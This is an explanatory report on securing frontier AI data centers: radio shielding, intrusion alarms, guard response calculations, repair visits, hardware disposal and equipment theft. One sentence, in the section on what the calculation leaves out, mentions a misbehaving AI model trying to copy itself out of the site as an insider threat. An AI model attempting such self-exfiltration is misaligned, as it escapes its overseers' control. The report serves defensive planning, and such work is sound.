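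To hide the swings in its power draw, the site has to store energy while the chips pause and release it when they work. If a 100 MW site drops by 30 MW for 0.3 seconds in each cycle, the energy is only 2.5 kWh, less than a typical household battery holds. But the equipment must deliver it at tens of megawatts and repeat this every second for months. The swings can also disturb the grid, which gives operators another reason to smooth them. Storage on this scale would not hide the start or end of a run, when consumption changes for hours.

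An operator could also disguise the training itself, but the available methods waste so much computing power that few companies would use them just to conceal their training schedule. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' study, the only strategy that evaded the detector required 93 to 267 percent more computing in small-scale tests.

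### Pipe breaks, fibre and protected cables

Electrical currents can flow along a pipe's metal wall even when radio waves inside the pipe are blocked. Plastic sections and insulating joints, like those used on sprinkler pipes in SCIFs, interrupt these currents. In a shielded wall, though, a misplaced plastic section leaves a hole in the shield. The pipe should be metal where it crosses the shield, with its whole circumference joined to the shield, and the plastic section should come after the crossing.

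Water can carry a signal across the plastic break. A plastic section 300 mm wide and 300 mm long, full of typical tap water, has a resistance of only about 85 ohms, which weakens a signal but doesn't stop it. Purified water conducts much less, as long as the operator keeps it clean. The connection to the shield is therefore the main protection for a large cooling pipe, and the plastic section supplements it.

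Optical fibre avoids the problem because glass doesn't conduct electricity. A fibre cable with no metal in its jacket can cross the shield through a narrow metal tube. A tube 10 mm wide and 50 mm long weakens a 10 GHz signal by about 130 dB and can hold many fibres. Copper links between racks should be inside the shield or have their own filters. Fast data links are hard to filter because the wanted signal is at the same high frequencies as the unwanted ones.

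Someone who reaches the fibre cable between two buildings can still tap it. A protected distribution system makes this harder. It is typically either a steel conduit with permanently sealed joints and locked junction boxes, which guards inspect regularly, or a conduit with a tamper alarm. US agencies use such systems mainly where secret data travels unencrypted through a less secure area.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and require them for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. This is strict but reasonable for short links, because an attacker who records encrypted traffic today may obtain the key later, and physical protection also makes the cable harder to cut. Running guarded steel conduit between cities is impractical, so those links have to rely on encryption.

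### What the SL5 standard requires

The SL5 standard requires TEMPEST measures for every Red Zone, and designers should build them in from the start as far as they can. These measures include radio shielding around the perimeter and dedicated power conditioning to prevent anyone from analysing the supply line. The standard bans wireless devices, so a data center may have to replace wireless temperature sensors, handheld scanners and door locks with wired ones. It also forbids windows unless a safety code requires them, and any such windows must stay shut and have radio and optical shielding.

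The shielded racks for systems that process protected models must meet NSA 94-106, a US government specification that calls for about 100 dB of attenuation over most radio frequencies up to 10 GHz.

For emanations measures in general, the standard refers to TEMPEST/1-92, whose full title describes laboratory test requirements. Such a document can help a company test equipment, but it doesn't specify how much signal a wall should block. That amount depends partly on the TEMPEST zone, a classification based on how close an eavesdropper could get, and the task force has not yet decided which zone applies.

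The risk from leaked radio signals depends heavily on how close a listener can get. NATO's emission limits for equipment have three levels, which assume a listener about 1, 20 or 100 metres away. In open air, a radio signal loses 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, so a listener at a fence 100 metres from a hall receives a signal 40 dB weaker than a listener at one metre would. A Red Zone in a San Francisco office may have a stranger on the other side of the wall, so it would make sense for the task force to set a stricter zone for offices than for halls on a fenced campus, even though the halls hold more chips. Distance offers no protection from a receiver planted inside the fence, or from signals that travel along cables.

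### Racks, halls or a room for the keys

A shielded rack protects against a receiver anywhere outside it, including one a technician has left in the same hall. Opening one rack for repairs exposes only that rack. But shielding each rack has the same drawbacks as a perimeter around each rack, and the springy metal strips that seal a shielded door wear out and collect dirt. Each rubber coolant hose must connect to a metal tube where it enters the rack. If the tube is 35 mm wide and full of water, its cutoff is only about 0.6 GHz, so it would need to be quite long or contain narrower channels.

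A shielded hall has far fewer doors and pipes, and technicians can work on the racks without breaking the shield. But one bad seam exposes everything in the hall, the filters are enormous, and the shield doesn't protect against a receiver inside.

Published research gives little reason to fear that a spy will read terabytes of weights by radio. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists leaked emanations as one of many routes, along with wiretaps, flaws in AI software and direct physical access. Almost any of the others would yield a complete copy of the weights sooner. This assessment is uncertain mainly because the SL5 standard assumes an attacker years ahead of public knowledge, and governments keep much of their work on emanations secret. *Kraken* also greatly reduced the number of recordings needed in only a few years.

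Encryption keys are a more serious concern. A common type of key is 32 bytes long, while a trillion weights at two bytes each take up about 60 billion times as much space. Equipment may also use the same key millions of times, which lets an eavesdropper collect repeated recordings that a training run doesn't provide. Researchers recovered keys from emanations long before they tried the technique on AI models. An attacker who recovers a key still needs a copy of the encrypted weights.

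It therefore seems sensible to put the equipment that stores the master keys in a small room with full 100 dB shielding, filtered power and no water pipes. Such a room might draw a few kilowatts, so its filters and doors are standard products. The room doesn't protect every key, because under the SL5 standard the AI chips decrypt the weights and need keys to do it. The company can give the chips separate keys that expire quickly, which limits how many recordings an eavesdropper can collect of any one key.

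For the rest of the site, a moderately shielded hall with filtered cables, well inside the fence, looks like better value than 5,000 racks built to the full specification. The task force is considering a reduced specification for racks. It could decide by measuring the signals that escape from a running rack of current AI chips at various distances, then setting the attenuation to cover them with a generous margin.

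Owners can also test the finished shield by placing a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. They should do this before the racks arrive, when a bad seam is still easy to reach, and again whenever someone adds a pipe or replaces a door.

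## Intrusion detection and the time guards need to respond

An intruder with enough time and the right tools can get through any wall or shield, so guards have to learn of the attempt and arrive before it succeeds. An intrusion detection system provides the warning. It consists of sensors, the lines that carry their signals, and a monitoring station where operators receive the alarms.

For Red Zones, Thiergart and colleagues adopt the alarm chapter of the ICD 705 manual, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, and ask for sensors on every entry point and motion detection inside. They mention fences and controlled areas as outer layers but set no alarm rules for them, so the operator has to decide what to install between the road and the building.

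### Sensors, lines and backup power

Large sites usually combine several kinds of sensor, because each kind responds to a different sign of an intruder and to different harmless events.

| Sensor | What it responds to | Common harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| On the fence | Vibration or movement of the fence | Wind, animals |
| Buried in the ground | Footsteps, or a change in the electrical field around a cable | Nearby traffic, wet soil |
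| Radar | Movement across open ground | Animals, moving vegetation |
| Door switch | A door leaving its closed position | A door that fits badly |
| Vibration sensor on a wall | Drilling, cutting or hammering | Machinery, building work |
| Indoor motion sensor | Body heat or movement | Warm air currents |

Fence sensors give guards the most time to respond, but they are exposed to the weather and produce more nuisance alarms than indoor sensors.

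The manual's rules mainly cover the building. Every perimeter door needs a switch and a motion sensor, and emergency exits must stay alarmed 24 hours a day. The switch must raise the alarm before the door has opened further than its thickness, about 44 mm for a typical door. Motion sensors must cover the areas an intruder could reasonably reach, including walls shared with less secure space, unless the official decides other layers already protect them.

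Some of these sensors are difficult to use in data halls because pumps shake the walls and racks blow out warm air. The manual requires a test before accreditation, when a new hall may still be empty, and further tests every six months. A company would learn more by running the racks at full load during the first test, using work that doesn't need protection, and by repeating the test whenever the cooling changes.

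The sensors report to a control unit inside the secure area. Only cleared staff may switch it on or off, and the system records who did. A line runs from the control unit to the monitoring station. Alarm lines are normally supervised, meaning they carry a signal even when nothing is happening, so a cut cable or dead transmitter also causes an alarm. The manual calls for encryption on lines outside the perimeter, but allows sealed metal conduit as an alternative for sensor cables.

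The SL5 standard requires the protected network to have no connection to the outside world, but alarms still have to reach guards who may be in another building. The alarm system therefore needs its own wiring, with no link to the training network. The sensors also have to be wired, and optical fibre is the simplest way to run the alarm line through a shielded wall.

The manual requires 24 hours of backup power from batteries, generators or both, and the monitoring station must show when the power source changes. A data center already has plenty of backup power, but the alarm system should have its own batteries because an intruder may arrive during an outage when the generators are not working properly.

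A failed sensor must cause a continuous alarm until someone investigates, and a technician must start repairs within four hours. If the system can no longer do its job, cleared staff have to occupy the SCIF, or guards have to watch its whole exterior, until the system works again. A data center operator could follow this rule for one hall, but would hardly have enough vetted people to fill all 34 halls of the 500 MW model site if the control equipment for all of them failed at once. This is a good reason to give each block of halls a separate control unit.

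### From an alarm to a guard at the door

The operator first has to find out what caused the alarm. Outdoors, a camera pointed at the same stretch of fence can show the cause in seconds. Indoors, the manual forbids audio or video monitoring as part of the alarm system unless the official approves it with suitable countermeasures, because a camera in an intelligence office could record secrets on desks and screens. A camera in a data hall would mostly record closed racks, so the case for allowing it there is stronger. The company could point cameras at aisles and doors, away from screens, and wire them to a monitoring room that is itself a Red Zone.

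Without indoor cameras, a guard has to investigate every alarm in person. The manual treats each alarm as an unauthorised entry until someone establishes otherwise.

Suppose guards have five minutes to respond. If the operator takes 45 seconds to check the camera and 15 seconds to dispatch a patrol, and the guards need a minute to collect equipment and pass through the building's doors, three minutes remain for travel. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 1.5 km in that time, and a guard running at 3 metres per second covers 540 metres. Police from the nearest town will rarely be that close, so a five-minute response requires guards on the campus, and a very large campus probably needs more than one guard post.

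Commercial operators are reducing their reliance on on-site guards. Dunton names this as a main reason for adopting new security technology, with remote monitoring centres and automated systems replacing fixed posts. A remote centre can check an alarm as well as a local one and frees guards for other work, but its staff cannot reach the hall to respond.

Guards may also be unable to enter on arrival, because the SL5 standard's escort rule makes no exception for them. SCIFs have a similar problem. Under the manual, the response force protects the facility until a cleared person arrives to inspect the inside, which can take up to 60 minutes after the alarm unless the official sets another time. Guards could reach the door in five minutes and wait outside for another 55. This wait may be acceptable if the intruder is trapped inside with paper documents, but an intruder in a data hall could use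 the time to wreck the hall. The company should either give guards the same vetting as technicians or write an emergency rule that lets them in and requires a thorough check of the hall afterwards.

### Five minutes or fifteen

The SL5 standard allows guards five minutes to respond for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock everything in approved containers when they leave. This is a simplified version of the US government's rule. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the standard also known as ICS 705-1, refers to federal regulations for the times. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage* sets them for Top Secret information as follows:

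| Storage | Guards arrive within |
|---|---|
| Approved container protected by an alarm | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with Security in Depth | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without Security in Depth | 5 minutes |

A container doesn't need an alarm if a cleared employee inspects it every two hours, or if it has a suitable lock and is protected by Security in Depth.

Thiergart and colleagues leave out the middle row of the table, although they also require Security in Depth. A Red Zone built to their standard would probably qualify for 15 minutes under the federal rule, but the standard as worded allows only five. They may have meant to be stricter or just to shorten the rule. The difference matters because the company's own security chief would decide whether to allow the extra ten minutes.

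A running data hall doesn't fit any of the government's categories well. It is not closed storage, because a rack isn't an approved safe. ODNI's continuous operation category is for a SCIF that is "staffed and operated 24 hours a day, seven days a week". A data hall's machines run continuously, but the category also requires people to be there at all times. The hall would qualify if the SL5 standard's two-person rule means that it may never be empty.

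The manual requires an alarm system only when a SCIF is unoccupied, on the assumption that the people who work there would notice a stranger. That is true in an office, but two technicians in a Red Zone that covers several noisy halls can't see most of it, and a row of racks may hide an intruder. The safest reading is that a running hall counts as open storage, with a five-minute response, even when someone is inside.

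The alarm can stay on while people work because the manual requires a control unit that can leave some sensors armed while others are off. The company could divide the hall into sections and disarm only the one named in a technician's work order. Anyone who entered another section would then set off an alarm. Technicians will sometimes do this by mistake, which adds work for the monitoring station.

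The Code of Federal Regulations applies these response times to private contractors only for classified material, so a commercial AI company is free to choose its own. The requirements for SCIFs may also change. The smaller changes that Stolley and colleagues reported in 2025 include stricter requirements for access control and camera technology. According to the Security Industry Association, a January 2025 memorandum requires all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028.

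More fundamentally, the government's response times don't account for how long the walls would delay an intruder. ODNI asks for construction that shows visible signs of a break-in, because part of a SCIF's purpose is to leave evidence. An agency can often change a code or a war plan once it learns that someone has copied it. A company can likewise replace a stolen encryption key, but it can't recall stolen weights. It needs to know whether the guards will arrive before the theft, which no fixed response time can establish for every building.

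### Calculating whether guards arrive in time

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs and tests security for US nuclear sites, developed a method that compares the intruder's time with the guards'. The analyst lists the steps an intruder must take to reach the target, with the delay at each step and the probability *P* that a sensor there raises an alarm. An alarm counts only if the delay still ahead of the intruder is longer than the guards' response time. The chance of interruption is then:

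chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × ...

with one term for each sensor that counts. Each term in brackets is the chance that a sensor misses the intruder, so their product is the chance that all of them do.

The table shows an invented route into a data hall. It assumes that each sensor fires as its step begins.

| Step | Delay | Chance of an alarm | Delay left at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
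| Fence | 10 s | 0.8 | 530 s |
| Yard | 40 s | No sensor | |
| Outer wall | 120 s | 0.7 | 480 s |
| Corridor | 60 s | 0.9 | 360 s |
| Hall wall and rack | 300 s | No sensor | |

If guards respond in 300 seconds, an alarm from any of the three sensors comes early enough for them to interrupt the intruder. The chance that all three sensors miss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, so the chance of interruption is 0.994. With a response time of 420 seconds, the corridor alarm comes too late, and the chance of interruption falls to 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. With a response time of 900 seconds, the chance is zero even if the fence alarm works perfectly, because the intruder reaches the rack after 530 seconds.

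The first and last of these are the five-minute and fifteen-minute rules. In this building, an operator who met the five-minute rule would have an excellent chance of interrupting the intruder, while one who relied on the fifteen-minute rule would have no chance.

The formula also helps an owner decide what to buy. With a 420-second response, an extra 90 seconds of delay at the hall wall would let guards respond in time to the corridor alarm, raising the result from 0.94 to 0.994. The same delay at the fence would change nothing, because it would be over before the later alarms. Extra delay is therefore most useful close to the target. With a 900-second response, better sensors would not help until the owner had brought the guards closer or greatly strengthened the walls.

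Fixed times make the result look more certain than it is, because a guard may be at the far end of the site and an intruder may struggle with a door. Sandia's fuller calculation, EASI, treats each time as an average with some spread around it. The table is based on a standard deviation of 30 percent of the average for every delay and for the response time, and on the assumption that every alarm message gets through.

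| Average response time | Interruption with fixed times | Interruption with varying times |
|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 0.994 | 0.93 |
| 420 s | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 900 s | 0 | 0.09 |

The second row changes most. A response time of 420 seconds leaves only a minute to spare after the outer-wall alarm, and ordinary variation often uses that up. An owner who wants a reliable result should aim for several minutes to spare, even though a design with less would pass.

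Guards may interrupt an intruder but fail to stop them. Analysts therefore calculate the effectiveness of the whole system by multiplying the chance of interruption by the chance that the guards win the encounter. If the guards win half the time, even a 0.994 chance of interruption gives an effectiveness of only about 0.5. Two guards can usually deal with a lone thief, but a private guard force might only delay an armed assault until police or soldiers arrive.

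The time guards have also depends on the intruder's goal and target. They have extra time to stop a thief, who still has to carry the drives away, but someone who wants to destroy racks or leave a device behind succeeds as soon as they reach the racks. The example applies to the second kind of intruder, but not to equipment in the yard, which an intruder would reach after ten seconds.

Unlike a paper archive, a data center could also respond to an alarm by erasing its machines' encryption keys, which takes seconds and would leave a thief with unreadable drives. But this would stop the training run. The manual allows up to one false alarm per section every 30 days, so a site with 34 halls could have about one a day, and automatic erasure would interrupt training intolerably often. A company might erase the keys only when two separate sensors detect an intrusion and an operator confirms it,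 and keep copies elsewhere so that work can resume.

### Nuisance alarms

A large campus might divide its fence, yard and buildings into 200 sensor zones. If each zone produces one nuisance alarm a day, the monitoring station receives one about every seven minutes. If an operator spends two minutes checking each alarm, the checks take almost seven hours a day. If the alarms arrive at random, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that another comes in while the operator is still checking the last. In practice, alarms also come in bursts, because a storm shakes the whole fence at once.

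The effect of nuisance alarms on operators' attention is worse than the added workload. Operators at the station would handle 73,000 nuisance alarms a year, and perhaps never a real one. An operator who has dismissed thousands of alarms caused by wind will expect the next one to have the same cause.

A US Justice Department guide for police reports that 94 to 98 percent of burglar alarm calls are false, and some police forces no longer respond without confirmation from a witness or a camera. Those alarms are mostly in homes and shops, where users set them off by mistake, so a professionally run site should have a much lower share of false alarms.

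The ICD 705 manual's limit on false alarms, including those caused by changes in the environment, is 30 times stricter than one a day. If a section exceeds the limit, someone has to find the cause and fix it. The limit is realistic for a quiet, empty office but would be very hard to meet outdoors, and Thiergart and colleagues don't say what rate an operator should accept at the fence.

Operators commonly reduce nuisance alarms by requiring two sensors to agree. If each sensor detects an intruder 90 percent of the time and they fail independently, both will fire in 81 percent of cases and at least one will fire in 99 percent. Requiring both removes most nuisance alarms but misses almost one intruder in five. The manual allows sensors that combine two technologies only if each can raise an alarm without the other. This rule results in more nuisance alarms but fewer missed intruders, which makes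 sense behind several walls. An owner might reasonably require both sensors to agree at a fence where deer could set them off.

### How well sensors perform

Government laboratories measure how often sensors detect intruders, but they generally restrict detailed results for individual products because those results would show an attacker what each product misses. Owners therefore have to rely heavily on tests at their own sites.

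In the manual's test for motion sensors, a tester takes four steps at about 76 cm per second, pauses, and repeats this through the room from different directions. The sensors must raise an alarm in at least three of every four trials. The test finds sensors that are badly installed or blocked by a new cabinet. Passing it is weak evidence of a high detection rate, because a sensor that detects a walker only half the time has a 31 percent chance of passing one set of four trials.

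Proving reliability takes more trials. If a sensor detects 30 walkers out of 30, the owner can be 95 percent confident that its true detection rate is above 90 percent. If it detects three out of four, the owner can be equally confident only that the rate is above about 25 percent. A company that enters 0.9 in Sandia's formula should therefore be ready to show about 30 successful trials for that zone, preferably in different weather if it is outdoors. Even these trials only test whether the sensor detects an ordinary walker, not a trained intruder.

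Performance also declines after installation. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), the US nuclear regulator's technical guide, covers testing, maintenance and monitoring as well as design. Data centers often have trouble with the installation itself. Dunton reports cameras meant to recognise faces but mounted about 5.5 metres up, and missing or wrongly installed parts that owners discovered only after the warranty had expired.

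Video analysis software is the most heavily promoted remedy for nuisance alarms. It is designed to distinguish a person from an animal or a moving branch before an operator sees the alarm. According to Dunton, users report reductions of up to 90 percent after a short learning period. Cutting 200 alarms a day to 20 would leave an average of one every 72 minutes, which an operator could check properly. But Dunton doesn't name the users, describe their sites or report how many real intruders the software missed.

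The UK government's i-LIDS programme independently tested video software on recorded scenes, including a strip of ground between two fences with distractions such as animals and changing weather. Software that passes can find people in scenes like these without constant false alarms. The tests don't measure how many alarms the software would remove on a campus with steam from cooling towers and builders working at night, so the 90 percent figure remains an industry claim.

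Still, the software is probably worth using outdoors. If it wrongly dismisses one real fence alarm in 20, the fence's detection rate in the earlier example falls from 0.8 to 0.76, and the chance of interruption with a 300-second response falls only from 0.994 to 0.993. That small loss is worth accepting if operators start to take alarms seriously again. The calculation assumes that the other sensors still work independently, so the same software shouldn't be able to dismiss every alarm on the route. An owner can test the software by running it alongside the old system for a few months, having staff pose as intruders, and counting how many each system misses.

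### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outside of the main uranium storage building. They painted slogans, splashed blood on the walls and struck the building with hammers before a guard confronted them.

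The Energy Department's inspector general reported a month later that the intruders had set off alarms as they crossed the perimeter, but that the people and equipment needed to assess the alarms and respond had failed. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been out of order for about six months. Guards in the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive was slow to take control of the scene. Reviews of the incident also described a site where people had grown used to frequent false alarms and to broken equipment waiting for repair.

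In Sandia's terms, the detection rate was close to 1 and the response time was far too long. The formula has no term for an operator who sees an alarm and does nothing, so the analyst has to add one. If the staff act promptly on only half of real alarms, the 0.994 in the example falls to about 0.5, and adding sensors will not raise it much. The analyst also can't assume that the layers fail independently, because the same tired operator receives the alarms from all of them.

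Y-12 is only one case, and the activists did not get into the building or seriously try to. But the site had armed guards, several fences and decades of experience with this method of planning, and the problem still came to light only when three amateurs got onto the site. A new AI campus is likely to have fewer guards and fences and less experience. It will also have builders on site for years, so its guards will hear hammering every day and may mistake an intruder's for construction work.

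### What the calculation leaves out

An insider, such as a technician with a badge, can pass the fence, outer wall and corridor in the example without causing an alarm, and the sensors in the work area are off because someone has to work there. The formula therefore gives a zero chance of interrupting this person, so sites have to rely on escorts and entry checks instead. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misbehaving AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and motion sensors don't help against that either.

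The probabilities are another weak point. A figure such as 0.7 for the outer wall may come from a manufacturer, a few walk tests or an expert's guess, and the formula uses it the same way regardless of its source. The result can be given to three decimal places even when the inputs are barely reliable to one. Delay times are also uncertain because they depend on the attacker's tools and skill, and the attacker assumed at SL5 can afford to build a copy of the wall and practise on it. It is safer to run the calculation with pessimistic figures and see which design still works than to aim for a particular score.

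The result also applies to only one route. An intruder will look for the weakest one, so the site's score is the lowest score among all its routes, including the roof, the loading dock and the service corridors. The analyst can start from the register of openings described earlier. Every new hall adds routes, and a temporary gap in the fence for builders can remove the first sensor and its delay from all of them, so the company has to repeat the analysis at each stage of construction.

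Response time is the easiest input to measure and, in the example, the one that matters most. The company can trigger an alarm without warning at different hours, in bad weather and during a shift change, and record when a guard able to act reaches the hall. After 20 or 30 exercises it would know the average response time and how much the times vary, and could use its slowest results in the calculation.

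## Controlling the people and equipment that pass through the doors

Fences, walls and alarms offer little protection against a repair technician who works for a spy, because the technician has permission to be in the hall. The work order gives the technician a reason to open a rack, and nobody is surprised when they leave with a piece of hardware. The site can't keep technicians out, because equipment fails every day.

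### A repair visit

A technician's visit starts at the front desk, where a guard compares the technician's face and badge with a work order that lists the hall, the rack and the hours. The technician leaves phones, watches and other wireless devices in a locker. The company can keep a set of tools inside the hall so nobody has to search a toolbox on each visit.

The technician then enters a vestibule. After the outer door closes, the technician proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a badge and a fingerprint, while sensors check that nobody else has slipped in. The inner door unlocks only after these checks pass. This makes a borrowed badge much less useful, but a corrupt employee with a valid badge can still get through.

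Thiergart and colleagues require these vestibules at every entry and exit of a Red Zone, which is awkward for deliveries and fire exits. A full rack can weigh more than a tonne, so the delivery vestibule has to be large, and someone must check behind the crates before the inner door opens. Fire exits have to let people out without delay, so an alarmed door that opens only from the inside is probably the best an operator can do.

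The SL5 standard has five vetting tiers. Inside, someone from the highest tier must escort everyone outside that tier, including fourth-tier employees and the manufacturer's engineers, and the company must log everything the visitor does. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. Restricting unescorted entry is normal for government sites. For example, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires anyone who enters a Top Secret area alone to have the right clearance and briefing.

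The SL5 draft does not specify whether the escort counts as one of the two authorised people, so a visiting engineer might need one companion or two. It also does not specify how close together the two authorised people must be. In a Red Zone covering several halls, they could comply while standing 200 metres apart. The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter, because each person must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. A data center should adopt the military rule. The escort would then need to understand the repair well enough to notice when a technician opens the wrong panel.

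The same draft bans cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones. The ban comes under a NIST control on conferencing devices, so the task force may not have had security cameras in mind. As worded, though, the ban would cover them, and only the people in the room could report what happened there. An operator that wants wired cameras in the aisles should ask the task force to clarify the rule.

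At the rack, the technician scans the failed part's serial number, then replaces the part. The escort checks both parts' serial numbers against the work order and seals the old part in a numbered bag. At the exit, a guard checks the bag and searches the technician. The SL5 draft requires a vestibule there but doesn't mention a search. SP 800-53 has an optional control for such checks.

### How many visits a large site needs

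Meta published unusually detailed failure figures in its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, 419 unexpected faults interrupted the run. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which comes to about six a day. An H100 and its share of the server and network draw roughly 1.4 kW, so the 500 MW model site could run about 357,000 of them:

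6 × 357,000 / 16,384 ≈ 130 hardware faults a day

The number of repair visits could be lower, because a restart clears some faults without anyone touching the machine, or higher, because a broken fan or spare drive needs replacing even if it never stopped the run. The figures are also two years old, and newer chips sit in denser racks that may fail at a different rate.

If each fault needs a 90-minute visit by two people, the visits take 390 hours of work a day. That requires about 65 people on duty, each spending six hours in the halls, and about 90 on the payroll to cover weekends. The earlier estimate for power equipment inside the perimeter was only 18 visits a day.

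Thiergart and colleagues seem to have designed the top tier for a small group of weight custodians, and putting 90 technicians in it would mean more screening. Candidates fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, the company interviews them and their references, and it screens them again every 13 months. A bigger group also gives a foreign intelligence service more people to approach. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing to spy in a given year, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 1 percent for ten people and 9 percent for 90.

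The two-person rule is meant for this problem, since a corrupt technician needs either a corrupt partner or an inattentive one. NIST suggests rotating duties to make collusion harder. If a company paired 90 technicians at random every day, two particular technicians would work together about once every 89 days and would have an even chance of being paired within 62 days. Rotation slows collusion but doesn't prevent it. Assigning the rack at the last minute would also help, because the pair couldn't choose where they work.

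Repairing servers in batches means that people enter the hall less often. Training software can usually work around a failed server until someone replaces it. If each fault takes an eight-chip server out of use and a crew repairs everything once a week, about 1 percent of the site's chips are idle on average. The repairs take the same number of hours, but for most of the week the hall can be empty with every motion sensor on, provided that the two-person rule applies only when somebody is inside.

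### Drives and chips that leave the site

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard has no controls for the removal of storage media. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. One Impact Level 6 control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MP-5(3) Media Transport*, requires a named custodian whenever storage media travel outside controlled areas.

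Drives need the strictest treatment because they keep data without power. Deleting the encryption key is not always enough, because a broken drive may fail to delete a key stored on it, and the encryption may be misconfigured. It is safest to delete the key and then destroy the drive before it leaves the secure area, with two people watching. The US National Security Agency's standard calls for reducing solid-state drives to particles no larger than 2 mm.

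Destroying every failed drive is affordable. Drives caused only three of Meta's 419 interruptions. At that rate, about one drive a day would fail at the model site, though separate storage systems would add more.

**Chips** are a harder case. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a failed chip should carry no weights out of the building, but it may still hold encryption keys. In Meta's figures, faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions, which scales to about 89 a day at the model site. If every interruption required a new $30,000 chip, destroying the failed chips would mean writing off nearly $1 billion of hardware a year.

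Most companies would want to return failed chips to the manufacturer. This seems acceptable if the company first deletes the keys and blocks the chip's identity, so that no machine on the training network will accept the chip again. Any board that stores data permanently and can't be erased should be shredded.

A technician could also report a working chip as faulty and steal it. To prevent this, someone on another shift should test each part before it leaves, and the company should check the serial number again at the exit and at the shredder or courier. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to have an identity key built in at the factory, so that the chips can be counted over the network. A chip that stops responding and has no work order may be missing. Cables, fans and power supplies have no such key, so people have to keep track of them.

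Replacement parts come in through the same doors and could contain a planted device. The SL5 standard calls for inspecting critical hardware before its first use, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Because nobody can do that properly while a technician waits, the company could inspect spares in batches, lock them in a store inside the perimeter, and have the storekeeper pick one at random for each repair.

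### Equipment thefts in 2026

So far, thieves have mostly taken data center equipment before it reaches the site. Reports in October 2026 put losses of equipment in transit at more than $100 million since June. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, traces this estimate to NBC News, which based it on interviews with industry leaders and investigators rather than a count of police reports. NBC separately identified about two dozen thefts since 2025.

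Another widely quoted figure, $150 million, comes from Overhaul, which sells freight security. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes it as the total since Overhaul started tracking these losses. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* gives the same sum for this year alone and credits CargoNet, another tracking firm. That looks like a mix-up, because the article then quotes Overhaul's chief executive.

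Land Line reports that Overhaul also claims thefts of more than $30 million now happen weekly. That would be about $390 million a quarter, yet CargoNet estimated losses from all cargo theft in the US and Canada at $304.6 million for the second quarter of 2026. The trend is better supported than the totals. Verisk, which owns CargoNet, named enterprise computing hardware as a top target in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of cargo thefts fell 26 percent from a year earlier, while their value more than doubled.

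Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* lists a $38 million theft in Reno this year. Wilkins describes a trailer bound for a campus in Georgia that disappeared after another driver rammed its escort car. Police later found the trailer, but its $13 million of equipment was gone. In April, according to TechSpot, thieves stole 34,560 optical cables and 96 switch modules that were being shipped from Mississippi to Texas.

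Some of these reports have few sources. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* covers two similar rammings that WIRED reported. WIRED could not confirm them with five police agencies, but two freight-security specialists corroborated them.

Thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, a day before their planned delivery. In September 2026, other thieves stole two trailers, one marked with Nvidia's name, from a self-driving truck company's yard in Fremont. Rogelberg reports that both trailers held only sand, which the company uses as test weight.

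None of these reports describes thieves removing servers from a working AI data center, but thefts have happened at less protected sites. In Iceland, thieves took about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from data centers in late 2017 and early 2018, and the suspects police arrested included a security guard. An insider at an AI site would also have a strong motive, because an Nvidia DGX B300 server that costs about $550,000 in the US sells for more than $1.1 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware.

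Thieves use fraud more often than force. Land Line attributes 92 percent of thefts of high-value technology shipments to deception, such as a false carrier identity or forged paperwork. Someone may hand the load to a driver who appears to be authorised, which is the same weakness that a corrupt technician exploits. Loading dock staff should confirm every driver by calling a number they already have, not one printed on the paperwork.

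New servers contain no model weights, so these thefts cause financial losses and delays but don't expose secrets. Verisk told Fortune (2026) that the disruption can cost several times the value of the stolen goods. For a company worried about foreign intelligence services, the most dangerous load may be one that goes missing and is then recovered, because someone has had time to alter it. Police found the Fremont trailers within a day, already broken open. A company could apply the ICD 705 manual's overseas rule and refuse to install anything that has been out of its courier's sight.

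The encrypted drives that carry weights between sites should never go as ordinary freight, and the keys should travel separately.

### Rival tenants in one building

At a colocation site, several companies rent racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. According to an article on the news aggregator Drudge Retort, such sites make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers but hold only about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws, according to the article.

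That description fits small clusters better than frontier training, which needs whole halls or campuses. But in a shared building, a neighbour's staff have a lawful reason to be inside at any hour, so the fence and front desk don't count as layers against them. In the earlier example of a route into a data hall, with a 300-second response, only the corridor alarm would be left, and the chance of interruption would fall from 0.994 to 0.9. If the tenants also shared the corridor, the chance would be zero.

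Contractors add to the risk because the same local technicians may service both companies' servers. Anyone with regular access could plant a device nearby or fit an altered part without forcing a lock. The wire cages that often separate tenants are not solid on all six sides and let an eavesdropper get much closer to the equipment than a fence would.

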